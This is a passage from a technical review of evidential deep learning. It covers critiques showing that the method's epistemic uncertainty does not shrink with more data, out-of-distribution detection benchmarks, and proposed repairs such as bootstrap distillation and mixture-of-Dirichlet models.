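Shen and colleagues trained four evidential classifiers on datasets of real images of increasing size, then measured accuracy and epistemic uncertainty (average mutual information) on held-out images. Accuracy improved with more data, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant and never approached zero. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty, which ought to be a fixed property of the data, changed with λ. Both patterns also appeared on a synthetic problem with three clusters of points.

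Their default λ was 0.0001, which for ten classes gives a target pseudo-count of 10,010. At that level, the uncertainty that remains with unlimited data is small and might not matter much in practice. The more serious problem is that the reported uncertainty is nearly as low for a network trained on few examples as for one trained on many. In the coin example, the same λ gives a standard deviation of 0.0046 after ten tosses, compared with 0.131 for the posterior.

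### Regression with the evidence penalty

The best-known evidential method for regression, Amini and colleagues' deep evidential regression, combines the inner loss with the penalty λ|y − γ|(2ν + α) instead of the entropy regulariser. Jürgens and colleagues replaced this penalty with entropy in their simulation to make the regression and classification tasks comparable. The best evidence on the original penalty comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* by Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2023).

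They show that the penalty does not lead to a meaningful split between noise and ignorance. The three earlier networks with α = 3 make identical predictions but have ν values of 5, 1 and 0.2. Their penalties per unit of error are 13, 5 and 3.4, so the objective is lowest for the network with the smallest ν. From any ν above zero, training can reduce the penalty further by lowering ν and adjusting β to keep the predictions the same. As ν approaches zero, the noise variance also approaches zero and the whole predictive variance counts as epistemic, however noisy the data are.

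Yet the published results looked sensible, with low uncertainty near the training data and high uncertainty far from it. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained the same small network 50 times from different random starting weights, using 1,000 points from the cubic test problem and setting λ = 0.01. They tracked the parameters through the 500 passes of training.

The penalty pushes ν down at a rate proportional to the current error |y − γ|. Where the network fits the curve slowly, the errors stay large for longer and ν falls further. Once the fit is good, ν hardly moves, so the first few passes largely determine its final value. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the reported epistemic uncertainty is a proxy for the speed of convergence at each point. Slow convergence often goes together with scarce data, which would explain why the plots look plausible, but the numbers have no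 Bayesian or frequentist meaning and only relative changes are informative.

The fall of ν is also delayed because ν, together with α and β, affects the width of the predictive t-distribution, which the optimiser has to get right first. When Meinert and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this link, ν dropped to practically zero even for very small λ. The useful behaviour thus depends on stopping training before the loss reaches its minimum. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, explicitly uses early stopping, together with an entropy regulariser, and describes evidential learning as a heuristic.

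The noise estimates in the cubic problem were far too low. The true noise had a standard deviation of 3 at every input, but the estimate varied across the range and peaked at roughly 0.7. Even at that peak, the estimated variance was about 5% of the true variance. The width of the t-distribution was near 3, so the network had learned the overall spread correctly but attributed most of it to epistemic uncertainty.

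Noise that varies between inputs can also distort the epistemic estimate. In a second test, the target was a narrow pulse in the middle of the range, with a noise variance of 0.0001 on the left and 0.01 on the right. Noisy points produce large errors, which push ν down, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was higher on the right. A modified loss that divides the error by the predicted width made the estimate roughly symmetric.

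Another option, described in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, is to drop the penalty and fix the ratio between the two counts, 2α = rν. This removes the redundancy, but the user must choose r instead of λ. The epistemic estimate then also depends on α, which is hard to estimate in practice.

Meinert and colleagues also reran Amini and colleagues' indoor depth-estimation experiment with the original code. The reported epistemic uncertainty was nearly the same as the width of the t-distribution, which is normally treated as a measure of noise. They then trained an ordinary network that predicts only a mean and a variance, with no second-order distribution or regulariser. After 26,000 training steps, its standard deviation was a well-calibrated estimate of the noise. By 45,000 steps, it was less well calibrated but better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They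 suspect that a similar shift accounts for much of deep evidential regression's success on this task.

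## Other critics, defenders and proposed repairs

Three of the 2024 paper's five authors had already written two critiques of the method. In the 2022 critique, Bengs and colleagues require only that the reported uncertainty fall as the sample grows and vanish with unlimited data.

### What the earlier critiques prove

Bengs and colleagues use three theorems about a coin to argue that the common losses fail. Theorem 1 covers the unregularised outer loss, and Theorem 3.3 of the 2024 paper generalises it. Theorem 2 shows that some uncertainty never disappears if the regularisation weight λ is too large. By Theorem 3, a very small positive λ is no better than none, because complete certainty still gives the lowest loss.

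Shen and colleagues found that the proof of Theorem 2 wrongly takes the entropy of a Dirac distribution to be 0. The proof of Theorem 3 contains the same error. Correcting it leaves the conclusion of Theorem 2 intact but invalidates Theorem 3. The regulariser favours higher entropy, so if a Dirac distribution had an entropy of 0, its penalty would be finite, and it would be optimal for a small enough λ. Its entropy is actually minus infinity, so even a tiny λ gives a very narrow distribution rather than the complete certainty of a Dirac distribution.

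For the simulation in their 2022 paper, Bengs and colleagues divided the possible biases into 1,000 bins, so the entropy could range from 0 for a point mass to 9.97 for a flat distribution. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy fell from 9.62 after ten tosses to 3.22 after 100,000. They stress that this is still far from a point mass, but the uncertainty clearly responds to the data.

The reason appears to be how the simulation counted the penalty. Its results depend almost entirely on λ divided by the number of tosses. For example, λ = 0.1 with 100 tosses and λ = 10 with 10,000 tosses both give an entropy of 6.53. A direct calculation gives the same value if the penalty counts once for the whole dataset. The paper's formula counts it once per toss, which would keep the entropy at λ = 1 close to 9.97 at every sample size. The table therefore seems to describe a better-behaved objective than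 the one in the theorems.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* whether any other loss could do better. For ordinary forecasts, a loss is called a strictly proper scoring rule if forecasters can minimise its expected value only by reporting what they believe. Log loss is one example, since a forecaster who believes that heads has a 70% chance gets the lowest expected loss by reporting exactly 70%. The second-order counterpart would be a loss that a learner can minimise only by reporting its actual second-order distribution.

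The coin example shows why this is impossible. Suppose that one learner believes Beta(7,3) and another believes Beta(700,300). Both expect heads on the next toss with probability 0.7, so for any report Q and any loss L₂, both have the same expected loss:

0.7 L₂(Q, heads) + 0.3 L₂(Q, tails).

Any report that is best for one learner is also best for the other. Because their beliefs differ, an honest report cannot be the only best report for each of them. This argument follows directly from the paper's definition and applies to every loss that compares a second-order report with a single outcome.

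The paper's own theorems concern a broader class of losses, those that are proper in a weaker sense where the honest report only has to tie for best, but they need extra conditions. One case covers losses that fall exactly when the averaged probability of the observed class rises. The other covers some losses that are occasionally lower for a report with a lower averaged probability, as can happen with a strong regulariser. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are not exhaustive and conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable loss.

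In the January 2023 version, the first case is too broad. With two classes, the squared error of the averaged prediction meets that case's conditions but is still proper in the weaker sense. A learner who believes Beta(7,3) minimises this loss by reporting any distribution with a mean of 0.7, including Beta(7,3) itself. The exception doesn't help EDL, because the loss doesn't determine the width of the reported distribution.

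Shen and colleagues reply that the 2023 result has limited scope because most evidential methods minimise a KL divergence to a target distribution. This is only partly convincing. A network can learn to copy a sensible target if someone supplies one for each input, and the 2023 paper does not rule this out. In standard EDL, however, the target comes from single labels, and the KL objective can be rewritten as the outer loss plus a regulariser. The impossibility argument therefore applies, because this is a loss on observed outcomes.

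They also claim that Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 of the 2024 paper are simple corollaries of their own theorem, and that it does not cover Theorem 3.2, which concerns the inner loss. This is right for the outer log loss. As λ goes to zero, their fixed target shrinks to a point, the certainty that Theorem 3.3 describes. For positive λ they give the exact distribution, which is a stronger result than Theorem 3.4. However, Theorem 3.4 also extends to the inner loss, which their result does not cover. They add that the target differs from the reference distribution for every λ, but the widths can nearly match, as they did for the coin at 100 tosses with λ = 0.01.

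### Is a ranking enough?

Jürgens and colleagues accept that EDL can do well at OOD detection, since that task needs only a ranking. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. Multiplying every uncertainty by 1,000 would not change the score, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the uncertainties are the right size.

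Whether this matters depends on the use. A hospital that sends the most unusual 10% of its scans to a specialist needs only the ranking. To decide whether to pay for another 1,000 labelled scans, it needs to know how much of the uncertainty they would remove.

Shen and colleagues explain EDL's good detection results without treating the evidence as a measure of knowledge. They compare EDL with energy-based detection, which starts from an ordinary classifier. The classifier gets probabilities by exponentiating its raw outputs and dividing each result by their total. The total has no other role in the prediction, so a detector can use its negative logarithm, called the energy. Training lowers the energy for familiar inputs and raises it for examples of unfamiliar ones.

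In EDL, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, S, has the same role. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the target for familiar images is S = 10,010, which corresponds to an energy of −9.2. When the network outputs no evidence, S is 10 and the energy is −2.3. On this reading, S is a familiarity score, and a user can give it almost any scale by changing λ.

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 support the comparison. Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 and measured detection on four sets of unfamiliar or corrupted images. Smaller values gave better detection, although reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the target total from 20 to 10,010 and so trains the network to be far more certain from the same data. They then replaced the evidential objective with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and fixed target values. Detection was about as good as before, so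 the Dirichlet theory behind the original loss contributed little.

A comparison of existing methods gave stranger results. The AUROC scores below use mutual information as the measure of uncertainty:

| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Sensoy and colleagues' EDL | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
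| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Prior network (reverse KL) | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.3 | 14.9 |

Belief Matching uses the outer log loss with the KL regulariser and has no special means of recognising unfamiliar inputs. It still beat the prior network, which sees unfamiliar images during training, and both methods that estimate densities. Shen and colleagues found that the prior network was sensitive to batch normalisation, a common component of image networks. In a test, Posterior Network mapped unfamiliar images to the same high-density internal region as familiar ones.

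The energy-based reading also does not fully explain the success of Belief Matching. The method's objective sets S only for familiar inputs, and in a simple two-dimensional problem the method could not separate familiar regions from unfamiliar ones. The comparison with energy explains what S does when detection works, but not why S is low for unfamiliar photographs.

The ranking is not always reliable either. Natural Posterior Network scored below 50 on all four sets, so it usually assigned more uncertainty to the familiar images than to the unfamiliar ones. When Shen and colleagues instead measured uncertainty by the entropy of the Dirichlet, the same method scored 67.0 on house numbers, so two standard measures of the same kind of output disagreed about which images were usually more uncertain.

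### Defences and new variants

Some users accept these criticisms and treat EDL as a heuristic, as in the 2026 work on search clicks. This is consistent if they check the uncertainty ranking on their own task and don't read the scores as amounts of ignorance.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* examines why evidential networks often learn badly, and describes its work as "orthogonal" to the debate over what evidential uncertainty means. A standard evidential network reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, nearly 40 points below an ordinary classifier.

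The paper traces this to the function that keeps evidence from going negative. If the network gives an example no evidence for any class, the gradient is zero and the example has no effect on training. With an exponential function, the gradient is proportional to the evidence, so it is small but not zero. The paper also adds a term that encourages evidence for the correct class. This may well improve accuracy, but it doesn't answer the critique, because it doesn't tie the amount of evidence to the amount of data.

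Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend EDL on Bayesian grounds in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. A full Bayesian model represents uncertainty about the outcome, about the class probabilities at a given input, and about the network's weights. EDL uses a single set of weights, so it leaves out uncertainty about them. Liu and colleagues reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the weights and say that EDL measures uncertainty about the class probabilities, which they call "distributional". They agree with the critics that distributional uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data.

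This relabelling concedes the main point. The new label is a reasonable description of what the network outputs, but it gives up the original promise of showing how much the network has yet to learn. Shen and colleagues would still object, because they class distributional uncertainty as a kind of epistemic uncertainty and expect it to vanish wherever the training distribution supplies enough data.

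Liu and colleagues support their reading with the approximation that, for K classes and a large S, mutual information is about (K − 1)/(2S). For Beta(7,3) this gives 0.05, close to the exact value of 0.047. In their experiments, the evidential uncertainty closely followed mutual information and variance as they corrupted the images more heavily. But all three are calculated from the same Dirichlet distribution and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/S, so they would agree even if S were wrong. Disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks followed a different trend. That fits the distinction Liu and colleagues draw, but it also means EDL is a poor substitute for the ensemble.

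Their new method changes the prior and the schedule for λ. The schedule depends on the evidence that accumulates during training. It does not shrink λ as the dataset grows, a possible fix that Bengs and colleagues had suggested in 2022. The benchmark results are mixed. The method scored 92.6 at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, with a standard deviation of 6.0 between runs, against 85.0 for the best earlier variant. At separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, it scored 85.4, against 87.7.

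A more direct attempt at an answer comes from Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*. They replace the Dirichlet with a mixture of Dirichlets,

Σₖ pₖ Dir(α + τeₖ),

where eₖ has a 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere. Each component adds τ pseudo-counts to one class, and the network learns the weights pₖ as well as τ and α. The distribution can therefore have several peaks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose to 69.4%, from 45.9% for standard EDL, and on CIFAR-10 the method was only 1.3% slower at making predictions. It also improved on the earlier evidential methods in most detection tests.

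Yoon and Kim cite the critiques and test their method against one of them. They trained networks on between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured the average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set. With their method, uncertainty fell steadily as the training data increased, while standard EDL showed no consistent trend. This is evidence on the first requirement of Bengs and colleagues that a benchmark score could not have provided.

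But it doesn't show that the amount of uncertainty is right. The measure is a variance, which depends on the predicted probabilities as well as on the evidence. For a Beta distribution with ten pseudo-counts, the variance summed over the two classes is 0.038 when the mean is 0.7 and 0.0086 when it is 0.95. More data usually makes predictions more confident, so the measure can fall considerably even if the evidence stays the same.

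The objective also still fails to penalise concentration. Its two terms are an outer squared error and a second squared error that trains the weights pₖ. A flexible network could set the weights to the true class probabilities and raise α in the same proportions without limit. As in Theorem 3.3, the variance would go to zero and nothing else would get worse. In practice, spectral normalisation limits the evidence by restricting how strongly the network's outputs can vary, so the architecture limits certainty instead of λ. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method still relies on external regularisation and say that a better objective is needed.

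Their example of the benefit of several peaks is also questionable. For a handwritten 9 that looks like a 7, the network's distribution has separate peaks near the two answers. If the image is ambiguous, well-trained networks should all split their predictions between 7 and 9, and the reference distribution would have one peak in the middle. Two peaks would instead be right if further learning would show which digit it is.

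### Learning from retrained networks

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of a single trained network, which contains no information about how its predictions would have varied had it been trained on different data. Their repair, bootstrap distillation, is inspired by the reference distribution. They draw 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the training data, and train an ordinary classifier on each. They then train one evidential network to assign a high likelihood to the 100 classifiers' predictions at every training input.

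This avoids the 2023 impossibility result because the final network learns from probability vectors instead of single labels. Earlier methods used the same idea with different sources of variation, such as random starting weights or dropout.

In Shen and colleagues' test with growing datasets, the epistemic uncertainty from bootstrap distillation fell steadily towards zero. Its detection scores on CIFAR-10 were 97.2 for house numbers, 94.4 for clothing, 89.6 for Tiny ImageNet and 98.2 for corrupted images. These scores average only about half a point more than Belief Matching's, so the main argument for the method on this dataset is that its uncertainty falls as the data grows. Shen and colleagues report a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100.

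The method requires 101 training runs instead of one. Prediction still takes a single forward pass, so the method suits models that are trained once and used many times. Using fewer subsets would reduce the number of training runs, but detection improved as the number of subsets rose from 5 to 100, especially on CIFAR-100.

Even this method may not give the right width. Any two of the 80% subsets share most of their examples, so the predictions of models trained on them vary too little. For 100 tosses of the 70% coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.023 across such subsets, half the 0.046 of the reference distribution. Subsets with 50% of the data would give the correct value for the coin. The factor of two does not carry over exactly to neural networks, because their predictions also vary with their starting weights, but the choice of 80% affects the result much as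 λ does. The evidential network is also trained to match the predictions only at the training inputs, so its training does not directly determine its output elsewhere.

### Testing epistemic uncertainty on real data

The test with growing datasets is easy to run, but it checks only the direction in which uncertainty changes, so a network whose uncertainty is ten times too small at every sample size would pass. Comparison with the reference distribution also checks the size of the uncertainty, but it requires many fresh datasets.

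*A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only ordinary labelled data. It applies to methods that represent epistemic uncertainty by a set of candidate predictions, such as those of an ensemble. If the set is wide enough, the true probabilities should be among the candidates or their weighted averages. The test therefore looks for a weighted average that is calibrated, meaning that outcomes with a predicted probability of 70% occur 70% of the time. The weights can vary by input, because an ensemble member may be more accurate on some inputs than on others. If no weighting gives calibrated predictions, the test rejects the set.

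Passing the test is a much weaker result than failing it, because a set that contains every possible prediction always passes. The test can therefore detect overconfidence but not excessive caution. Calibrated predictions can also be wrong for individuals. If a disease affects 10% of patients, giving every patient a 10% risk is calibrated, even if some are nearly certain to have it. An evidential network outputs a distribution instead of a set, so to apply the test, a user would first have to decide which candidates to include, for example by keeping the most probable 95%.
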